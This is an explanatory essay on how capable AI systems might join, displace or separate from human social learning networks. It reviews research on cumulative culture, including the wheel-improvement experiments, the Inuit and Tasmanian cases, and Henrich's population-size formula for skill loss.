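# How highly capable AI systems would relate to human social learning networks

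## Social learning, cumulative culture and three ways AI could relate to them

A social learning network is a set of learners and the links that show who learns from whom. Most people belong to several. They learn to speak from their families, to read from teachers, and to fix a pump from a neighbour, a manual or a stranger's video. Many researchers, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, hold that these networks explain more of the human species' power than individual intelligence does.

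If that is right, an AI system that outperforms any one person has not necessarily matched humanity, as Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Even a gifted person owes most of what she can do to the stock of knowledge that a network of people has discovered and kept in minds, practices, texts and objects. Highly capable AI systems could relate to the human network and its stock in three ways. They could join the network and add things that people can use. They could displace people from it by taking over so much of the discovery, teaching and storage that people learn less from one another. Or they could build up a separate stock among themselves. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms from the study of culture.

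### Learning from others and learning alone

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines social learning as learning through social experience, such as observing or interacting with others. Individual learning happens without that input, through trial and error and the learner's own reasoning. Biologists often count learning from another animal's products as social too, as *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information in wild jays* does. By this wider definition, reading a book is social learning, and so is taking a pump apart to see how its maker solved a problem. Most real learning mixes the two kinds, as when an apprentice watches someone weld and then learns from her own failed attempts.

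Who learns from whom depends on what they are learning. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, asked all 132 inhabitants (aged 4 to 75) of a BaYaka village in the Republic of the Congo with whom they shared foraging skills and with whom they shared news of where food was. From the answers they estimated a network for each kind of knowledge. The skills network had 408 links, mostly running from older to younger people, and only 8% of them ran both ways. The food-location network had 689 links, and 45% of them ran both ways.

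Some of the know-how that passes along such links is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and often cannot state it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the standard illustration, studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published in journals, but nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visits and telephone calls to a group with a working laser, or after someone moved from one group to another.

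Collins later described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Somebody who knows that this detail matters can write it down in a sentence, so some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. Collins also made the stronger claim that all knowledge, even algebra, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate.

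### What makes culture cumulative

*Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) describes cumulative culture as the gradual improvement of cultural traits as innovations accumulate across individuals and generations. This goes beyond the traditions that many animals have, and it produces things no individual could invent alone, such as a smartphone or the standard model of particle physics. Researchers call the mechanism a ratchet because each useful change tends to persist while people work on the next one.

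*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) draws four minimum conditions from the varying definitions of the term. The first is variation, in which somebody does something new through insight, luck or a copying mistake. The second is transmission. If a hunter devises a better snare but dies before anyone has watched her set it, the improvement is lost. The third is that the new behaviour must be an improvement on some measure that matters to the learners, such as the sharpness of a blade. First names don't meet this condition, because they spread by social learning and change from decade to decade without getting any better. Some changes in birdsong seem similar. The fourth is repetition, in which later learners improve on the earlier improvement. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced, but the tradition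 did not develop further.

Homing pigeons meet all four conditions. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, which Mesoudi and Thornton review, one bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with a naive partner. The experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, through five "generations". These chains ended with shorter routes than single birds or unchanging pairs found over repeated flights. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that even simulated navigators without sophisticated communication or thought can produce the effect. The four conditions are therefore easy to meet, and a population of AI programs that met them would not yet have anything like human culture.

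The pigeons' improvement is not open-ended, because a route cannot be improved once it is as short as possible. Mesoudi and Thornton list further features that researchers have observed in human culture but not in other species. Later steps depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Lines of invention branch and recombine. People find new uses for existing products, as they did for Viagra, which started out as a treatment for angina. Inventions can also create new problems, as the car did for makers of rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these features, and not the basic four, account for human ecological success. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2021), Derex similarly distinguishes refining a technique that exploits a fixed set of natural phenomena from bringing ever more phenomena into use.

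How much a culture can build depends partly on transmission fidelity, which *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* defines as the degree to which social learning preserves information. Small differences in fidelity compound as information is passed on. If each learner retains 90% of the recipe they are taught and nobody restores the missing steps, about 35% of the original is left after ten handovers. With 99% retention, about 90% is left.

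Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this idea in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. The simulated group started with two of ten possible basic traits. At each of 5,000 steps, it invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss stood in for fidelity, since traits that learners copy accurately last longer. Small changes in fidelity were enough to set off accumulation. Combining traits mattered less, and inventing new ones from scratch hardly mattered. The model leaves out individual learners and population size, so it can't show how accurate real copying has to be. Later experiments also qualified the result. Derex reports that rough copying can be enough when a learner can work out from a finished object how it was made, as with some pots.

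### How AI systems acquire and pass on information

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, so that the model better predicts the next piece of text. This is social learning by the wider definition above, since the model learns from what people have written. However, it does not store the texts as a library would. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view of Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that large models are a cultural technology that returns "lossy" versions of the texts behind it. The model also does not choose its sources, whereas a child decides whom to believe. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) points out that a team of data scientists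 curates the training material for standard AI systems.

Reinforcement learning is closer to individual learning. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaGo as an example of a system whose strategies are both better than human ones and "alien" to human culture. The score can also come from a teacher, which makes the learning partly social. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) sets up training as a lesson in which a student model learns to use another model's comments.

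Both methods change the weights, but a trained model can also take in information without changing them, by reading text supplied during a task. Given a laboratory's notes, it can answer questions about them, but it retains nothing after the task unless something saves the result. So many agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, save notes to files and read them again later. Other agents can read the files, and so can people if the notes are in a language they understand.

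The last route, copying a trained model, has no human counterpart. The model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. The copy has every skill of the original, including skills that nobody has ever described. The British laboratories had to send people to look at a laser to acquire that kind of know-how. People cannot read skills from a model's weights, so they have to learn from what the model writes, says or does.

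There is some debate about whether learning from an AI system is social learning. Gökce Sahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, notes that a language model is not a social agent and that the old division between social and non-social learning has blurred. If social learning includes learning from what people produce, learning from a model is easier to classify as social, because its answers derive largely from what people wrote. It is harder to classify when the system discovered the answer itself.

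### Joining, displacement and separation

The possible relations differ in who adds to the stock of knowledge, who can learn from it, and who could pass it on if the AI systems were switched off.

| | Who adds to the stock | Who can learn from it | Who could pass it on without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | People and AI systems | People and AI systems | People |
| Displacement | AI systems more and more, people less and less | People in principle, but fewer of them do | Fewer and fewer people |
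| Separation | AI systems, to a stock of their own | AI systems | Nobody, as far as that stock goes |

An invented case shows how the answers differ. A new fungus is destroying a farming region's bean crop. An AI system uses field records and laboratory tests to find a treatment: soaking the seed in a weak salt solution, at a temperature that depends on the variety, and sowing late.

Suppose the developers publish the treatment and the reasons for it. Agricultural advisers try it on test plots, learn what properly soaked seed feels like, and show farmers how to do it. One farmer notices that cold soil calls for a shorter soak. Her neighbours copy her, an adviser writes up the change, and the next version of the AI system learns from the report. In this case, the AI system joins the social learning network. If the system becomes unavailable, the farmers go on treating seed and teaching others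 to do so.

Joining requires more than training on human text, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says gives a system access to cultural transmission "in a limited form". The system also has to contribute something that people can learn, use and pass on. Publishing it may not be enough, as the laser builders found. If the report left out the feel of the seed, the treatment could be in print without anyone in the region being able to carry it out.

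In a second version of the story, the treatment reaches farmers through an app. They photograph a leaf, the app returns a dose and a sowing date, and harvests are better than they have ever been. The developers hide nothing, but few people open the explanation, which is one tap away. Farmers stop comparing notes, the advisory service closes because too few people call, and young farmers never learn to tell fungal damage from drought. When the app fails, some people remember last year's dose, but nobody can adapt it to a new strain. The region has also lost diagnostic skills it had before the AI system arrived. This is an example of displacement, which good advice can cause as easily as bad advice.

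Two papers describe ideas similar to displacement. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models AI as either a complement to human learning or a substitute for it, a contrast much like the one between the advisers and the app. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes AI agents gradually displacing the mechanisms by which communities produce, select and transmit culture. Its definition also requires that culture no longer primarily serves human flourishing and that people can no longer recognise what has happened. Displacement requires neither, since a farmer may know she has forgotten how to diagnose a bean plant and think the loss is worth it.

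In separation, a population of AI agents runs the seed works and the field machinery. The agents record their trials in a compressed notation, developers train new agents on the records, and after some years the operation relies on a theory of plant disease that no agronomist has read. Farmers receive clean seed. Human agronomy may still be doing well, with its own journals, students and less effective treatments. If the agents stop, the agronomists can still pass on everything they ever knew, but that does not include the agents' treatment, and nobody can interpret the files that remain. Unlike displacement, which erodes human knowledge, separation leaves it intact while a second body of knowledge accumulates among the agents. This kind of accumulation has a small-scale precedent in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents based on language models extended one another's artifacts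 into cumulative lineages.

The answers to the three questions come in degrees. If only three engineers at the developer understand the bean treatment, people can still pass it on, though barely. The answers can also differ between fields, much as the BaYaka learn skills through one network and food locations through another. A single region might join with AI systems in treating crop disease, replace its weather lore with a forecasting app, and buy fertiliser from a plant whose chemistry only machines understand. These relations can also change over time. If someone learned to read the agents' notation and taught it to students, separation in that field would become joining. If the students later relied on an app to read the notation for them, joining would become displacement.

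## Whether human capability comes from culture or individual intelligence

The claim that social learning networks explain most of human power comes largely from the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, the ecologist Peter Richerson and the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna. Their critics agree that people learn a great deal from one another. The two sides disagree about whether people mainly pass on ideas that somebody worked out by reasoning, or practices that improved over generations without anyone fully understanding them.

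### The cultural account

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask how tropical foragers came to occupy almost every habitat on land within about 60,000 years, when local genetic changes explain only a small part of it. Their answer has three premises:

1. People on their own can solve few of the problems that surviving in any one habitat poses.
2. People copy one another accurately and choose whom to copy, so useful practices spread even when nobody knows why they work.
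3. Small improvements outlive their inventors and build up over generations.

"The Cultural Niche" (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) concludes that human success rests mainly on know-how passed down through generations. People may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat.

People can adopt better tools without understanding why they work, by copying whoever gets the best results. If your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you can copy its greater thickness, gentler taper and different sinew plait without knowing that only the plait matters. The useless features do little harm, and the good plait spreads. A slight random change to a reasonably good bow has nearly an even chance of improving it, while a large one will probably ruin it. Someone who inherits a good bow and tinkers with it can therefore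 end up with a better one than a cleverer person who starts with a branch.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) extend the argument from foragers to inventors in *What Makes Us Smart?*. They describe a population as a collective brain, whose connected members invent and retain more than any of them could alone. As evidence, they note that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one independent discoverer, which suggests that the ideas behind them were already circulating and that no single genius was indispensable.

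Newton and Leibniz's independent discovery of calculus doesn't show that any two educated Europeans of their day would have found it. Some inventions were also far from inevitable. Henrich and Muthukrishna themselves note that people seem to have invented the wheel only once.

### What people can work out alone

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and sewed their boots with a waterproof double stitch. They burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. To catch a seal, a hunter covered its breathing hole with snow, laid a piece of down over the remaining gap and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move.

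Sir John Franklin's British expedition reached the island in 1846 with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships. When food ran short the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

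Other expeditions ended much as Franklin's did. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how Robert Burke and three companions set out across Australia in 1860 with camels and twelve weeks of food. Only John King survived, by living with the local Yandruwandha people. *Cultural evolution* (2015) adds a case from a much milder environment. Convicts who escaped into the Tasmanian forest in 1822 had a steel axe and spent only three months there, but the only ways they found to eat were stealing from Aboriginal foragers and killing and eating one another.

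Researchers picked these stories of disaster after the event, and the stories do not include castaways who coped. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning weakened Franklin's men, and a ship's company needs more food than a small band of hunters. The explorers also had only a couple of years to work out what the Inuit had developed over many generations. Their failure shows that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. It shows little about how the Inuit built up that knowledge, which may have taken a good deal of clever reasoning by individuals.

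A case from northwest Greenland avoids some of these problems because it involves people who had grown up in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and the survivors followed custom by burying the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few char although the streams were full of them. They remembered that the tools had existed but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population began to grow.

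This is better evidence for the first premise than Franklin's expedition, since the survivors knew the habitat and what they were trying to make. But it is a single case, and a small group recovering from an epidemic may have had little time or material to spare for failed attempts at building kayaks.

### How people and apes copy

If humans are more capable than other apes because they copy accurately, they should outperform other apes by more in social learning than in reasoning about objects. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and chimpanzees got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right, roughly twice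 the apes' score.

David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have since objected that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had spent their whole lives among people who pointed at things for them, and the testers were human. Equal scores at age two and a half also do not mean that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about tools.

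Other experiments test how faithfully children and chimpanzees copy. An adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that help and some that plainly do not. Boyd and colleagues report that children, in both Western and small-scale societies, copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Skipping them is more efficient in the laboratory, but copying everything is safer when learning a real craft, because the learner often cannot tell which steps matter.

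Claudio Tennie and colleagues go further and argue that apes hardly copy know-how at all. On their view, an ape that sees another using a stick becomes interested in sticks, then reinvents the technique. Each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the techniques its members could discover alone. In support of this, captive chimpanzees began to scoop algae with sticks when experimenters gave them the materials, although they had never seen wild chimpanzees do it.

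Recent experiments count against the strict version of this claim. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that 66 sanctuary chimpanzees failed for three months to work a device that required them to fetch a ball, hold open a drawer and put the ball in. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. So chimpanzees can learn skills from others that they failed to invent themselves. The difference between apes and humans therefore seems to be one of degree, and copying alone cannot explain all of it.

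Cecilia Heyes accepts that social learning matters but thinks people learn the skills behind it rather than inheriting them. In her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she compares imitation, language and the understanding of other minds to reading. Reading is too recent for humans to have evolved genes for it, yet schooling builds specialised reading circuits in the brain. Heyes thinks children likewise learn to imitate, for instance by seeing themselves in mirrors and being imitated by adults. In her view, genes contribute a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

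Her view predicts that newborns do not imitate. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found that they imitated none of the gestures tested. Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the infants did copy one gesture, sticking out the tongue. Boyd and colleagues hold that choosing whom to learn from develops early and without instruction. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that accurate transmission and teaching evolved as adaptations to the social life of foragers.

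Whoever is right about infants, Heyes's account gives culture a larger role, because the tools for learning would themselves be culturally inherited. Those tools would also be easier to lose, since a generation with less practice at learning from other people could become worse at it.

### Whether improvement requires understanding

According to the cultural account, tools can improve without people understanding how they work, though people may still understand something about them. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and so reduce their risk of poisoning, but Boyd and colleagues report that the women explain the taboos in quite different ways. Similarly, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, cite interviews with bow-makers among the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, as evidence that the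 makers have a limited grasp of what makes a bow efficient. However, a maker who cannot explain a bow may still have sound judgement about it.

Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, studied this question in a laboratory in Lille in 2019. They built a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two attempts. The wheel rolls faster when the weights sit close to the axle and when its centre of mass gives it a good start. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a comment that even physics and engineering students did not find this intuitive.

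Average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The first generation scored 4.6 on average and the fifth 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who received a theory about only one principle learned more about it and less about the other. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, later found that inherited theories restrict what people try, whether or not the theories are accurate.

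The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud read the 2019 result as a challenge to their own position. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), they object that most explanations of improving technology focus on social skills, such as imitation and teaching, and neglect technical reasoning. By this they mean the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one has learned to new situations.

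They also suspected a flaw in the test. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about a third of the time could have lost many points by choosing it. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

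A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). The speed of people's wheels was related to the quality of their written theories, which rose over the first four generations, but not to their scores on the paired-wheel test. The team concludes that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The 2019 finding that understanding did not improve therefore looks weak.

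In two experiments with 900 people, Saral and colleagues tested whether people can improve a wheel without understanding how it works. One group adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Another moved four abstract sliders that followed the same hidden rules. For the third group, the researchers assigned payoffs to slider settings at random, so there was nothing to understand. Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups.

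Having rules to discover did raise payoffs, by about 11 pence per attempt in the first experiment. Part of this advantage was luck, since many people began with symmetrical settings, which happened to pay well under the wheel's rules. When the task was redesigned to remove this head start, the advantage fell to about 4 pence, most of it gained in the first three generations. Seeing an actual wheel made no difference to payoffs in either experiment.

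So keeping what works can produce improvement even when reasoning cannot help. But the random-payoff task resembles drawing lottery tickets and passing on the best ones, because no step makes a later step possible. The task is also small. A chain of five people makes 25 attempts, which one person could make in an afternoon, so an individual could have invented the same wheel design. And the experimenters supplied the spokes, the weights and the twelve positions for each weight. Högberg and colleagues point out that an experiment cannot test invention if it leaves no room for it.

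Technical reasoning may matter more when information is incomplete. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that chains of people still improved a physical system when they received only partial or degraded information. Their solutions converged over the generations and their understanding grew, which suggests they were reconstructing what was missing. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, and those working alone refined their designs over later attempts.

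Some practices are much harder to reconstruct. Bitter manioc root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long soaking and toasting. Cyanide can cause harm over years in amounts too small to taste, so a cook who trusted her own judgement might well drop a step that seemed pointless. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses manioc to argue that some useful practices persist only if people do not act on their own reasoning.

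*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that copying a method without understanding it works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, only someone who knows why the method works can adapt it. Both points seem right. Faithful copying preserves a method that nobody understands, and understanding helps people adapt it to new circumstances.

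### Pinker's alternative

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes human capability mainly to reasoning, together with language and cooperation. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) notes that animals and plants evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour and poison. Other species can overcome these defences only by evolving in turn. Humans can overcome them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects, then building a trap or soaking the poison out of a plant.

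Language makes each discovery more valuable. Someone who gives away a fish no longer has it, but someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill. People therefore lose little by sharing know-how, and others can return the favour. This encourages cooperation, which gives people a reason to talk. Pinker thinks language, know-how and cooperation evolved together because each raised the value of the other two. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

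Pinker gives the example of a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, filled it with smoke from old termite nests and listened at the ground for movement. After several holes turned up nothing, one man knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the animal. As Pinker says, the hunters had inherited some of this know-how and improvised the rest.

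Boyd and colleagues give another example that mixes individual reasoning with copying, but in this one imitation and accident improved on a poorly reasoned design. In the 1820s a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which kept veering off course when he put down his paddle. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern, modelled on a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied it anyway, making cruder versions that they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position, the plates kept the kayaks steady. Over the next fifty years, small changes turned them into the modern kayak keel.

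Boyd and colleagues also argue against the idea that social learning helps simply by spreading the effort of discovery across many people. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units and working it out uses up 4, so someone who learns alone ends up with 6. When imitators are rare, nearly everyone they copy has worked out the answer, so they end up with almost 10 and imitation spreads. Imitators then increasingly copy other imitators, and when the environment changes, more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when imitators are right only 60% of the time, because they then average 6 as well. At that point the population is no better off than before anyone imitated.

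In this model, social learning raises the average only if it also improves the supply of good ideas. People can improve that supply by copying only when the answer is hard to work out, by building on what they copy, or by comparing several teachers. Copying that only saves effort therefore cannot fully explain human capability. Pinker's view remains possible, because judging when and whom to copy takes some intelligence.

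Part of the dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Pinker mainly wants to know why humans evolved the minds they have, while Boyd and colleagues want to know how people with those minds came to live in the Arctic. Genetic evidence may not distinguish between the two accounts. Pinker predicts that natural selection favoured genes for intelligence, language and social life. Henrich and Muthukrishna also expect selection for larger brains, but they think brains grew mainly to learn from others.

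### How much each contributes

All sides agree that culture is necessary. Pinker himself writes that the Inuit's settlement of the far north depended much more on parkas, kayaks and harpoons than on changes in their bodies. Individual intelligence is necessary too. Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik, but a chimpanzee could not have learned to build a sled by spending two winters with them.

If human capability requires both culture and individual intelligence, it may not divide into a fixed share from each, just as no particular share of a field's area comes from its length. One can still ask what happens when one of them changes, but the answer can depend on how much of the other there is. For example, in the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, social learning took hold only among learners with intermediate capacity, because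 those with very little had nothing reliable to teach one another and those with a great deal hardly needed teaching.

Culture and individual intelligence are also hard to measure separately, because culture makes individuals more intelligent. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that IQ scores in rural American towns rose sharply in the early twentieth century, as schools, roads and railways arrived. Some societies have traditionally had no words for exact numbers above three, while children elsewhere learn fractions in primary school. Pinker cites the same limits on counting to show that abstract reasoning does not come naturally. He adds that some people still invented modern knowledge and that everyone can learn it.

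The evidence is also lopsided. Franklin's men and the Polar Inuit show what happens when people of ordinary human intelligence lack local know-how, but nobody has observed the opposite case, in which a much more intelligent learner starts with the same knowledge as everyone else. Comparisons with apes come closest, but apes differ from people in temperament, language and upbringing as well as in reasoning. The human record therefore leaves open how much a learner who already had access to human culture would gain from greater intelligence.

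## How population size and connections affect what a group accumulates

If a population works as a collective brain, the same people should end up with better tools in a large, well-connected group than in a small, isolated one. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a formula for how many learners a group needs to keep a difficult skill from deteriorating. Archaeologists and psychologists have debated it since.

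### A formula for gaining and losing skill

In a hypothetical community of net-makers, each person's skill can be measured by a single number. In each generation, N learners find the best net-maker and try to copy her. Most fall short, but occasionally someone surpasses her through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead.

When learners copy a teacher, the typical loss, α, is how far their most common result falls below the teacher's skill. The spread, β, measures how much their results differ from one another. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The few learners in that tail raise the average to 0.577β above the most common result.

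The change over one generation then has two parts:

1. Learners gain by copying the best person instead of an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is expected to be β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. They lose something in the copying. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the formula:

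change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill therefore grows only if N is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577), where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. If α is 7 and β is 1, the threshold is about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.5 per generation, and with 300 it falls by about 0.7. In this example only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher, so a group of 616 usually produces nobody better than her. Average skill can still hold steady, because learners who do surpass her sometimes do so by a wide margin.

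The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 83 learners when α/β is 5 to about 4,550 when α/β is 9. Adding people brings diminishing returns. Doubling the group adds 0.69β to each generation's change, whether the group grows from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

The formula also implies that variation between learners is useful, because when people make different mistakes, some turn out to be improvements. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* gives creative writing as an example of a skill that is hard to copy but yields varied results. Advanced mathematics is also hard to learn, but novices tend to make similar errors, so it is harder for a small group to sustain.

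### What the formula assumes

The most demanding assumption is that everyone can find the most skilled person and copy her. In practice she may live too far away, or teach only her own daughters. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations they ran or cited, population size had no effect when everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour, and it mattered only within a certain range when people copied at random.

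Henrich considered a case in which learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. In his model, this multiplies the change in skill by p and does not change the population threshold. But that result requires children to copy their parents without any loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the group needs more people, at most about twice as many if half of the learners copy the best person.

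Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn in two stages. They learn first from their parents, then copy someone else if that person is clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, mostly say they learned their skills from a parent, yet boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. This makes it likely that some learners in most societies seek out experts, but it doesn't show that they can reliably identify the best of several hundred people.

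Henrich also assumes that learners cannot, on average, make up the loss by thinking for themselves. He accepts that they might do so with a simple tool, but argues that people find the easy improvements within a few generations. If α and β never changed, a group above the threshold would keep improving forever. More realistically, a skill becomes harder to copy as people refine it, until the gains and losses balance. Larger groups reach that point at a higher level of skill.

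The exact shape of the distribution matters less, since other bell-shaped curves give similar results. Some field evidence supports the Gumbel curve. Henrich and colleagues describe a study by Adrian Bell of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that Tongans had lost after European contact. Weavers were reconstructing it with the help of a museum specimen. The learners' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the skill could easily be lost again if the teachers were not good enough.

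N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be quite different from the number in a village or tribe. Trade and visits between groups raise it. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, but Henrich estimates that N was about 800 for a typical skill, because he leaves out children, older people who were unlikely to take up new practices, and whichever sex did not practice the skill.

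### Tasmania's missing tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People across the 200-kilometre strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and fine bone tools.

People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer.

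The formula can produce both trends at once. If N falls from 4,000 to 1,000, skills with α/β between about 7.5 and 8.9 begin to deteriorate, while easier ones continue to improve. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so the formula does not require any difference in intelligence.

He also argues that the cold climate cannot explain the small toolkit. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, has a similar climate, but its foragers stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Tiwi lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Their tools for getting food were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

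Vaesen and colleagues reply that the bone point is the only kind of artifact archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If isolation destroyed the most difficult skills first, the Tasmanians should have lost these before they lost bone points.

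Henrich suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the disappearance of bone points may reflect the loss of a harder skill, but clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to find. The evidence on fishing is also disputed. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which looks like the loss of a skill, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, which counts against that explanation without ruling it out.

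Tasmania may therefore be an example of the formula, but it is weak evidence. Many of the missing tools may never have been used there, and one island is not enough to tell whether isolation or something else was the cause.

### Comparing toolkits across societies

Islands are useful for testing the idea because the sea limits contact, so an island's population is closer to N than a mainland tribe's is. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about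 275,000, had 71.

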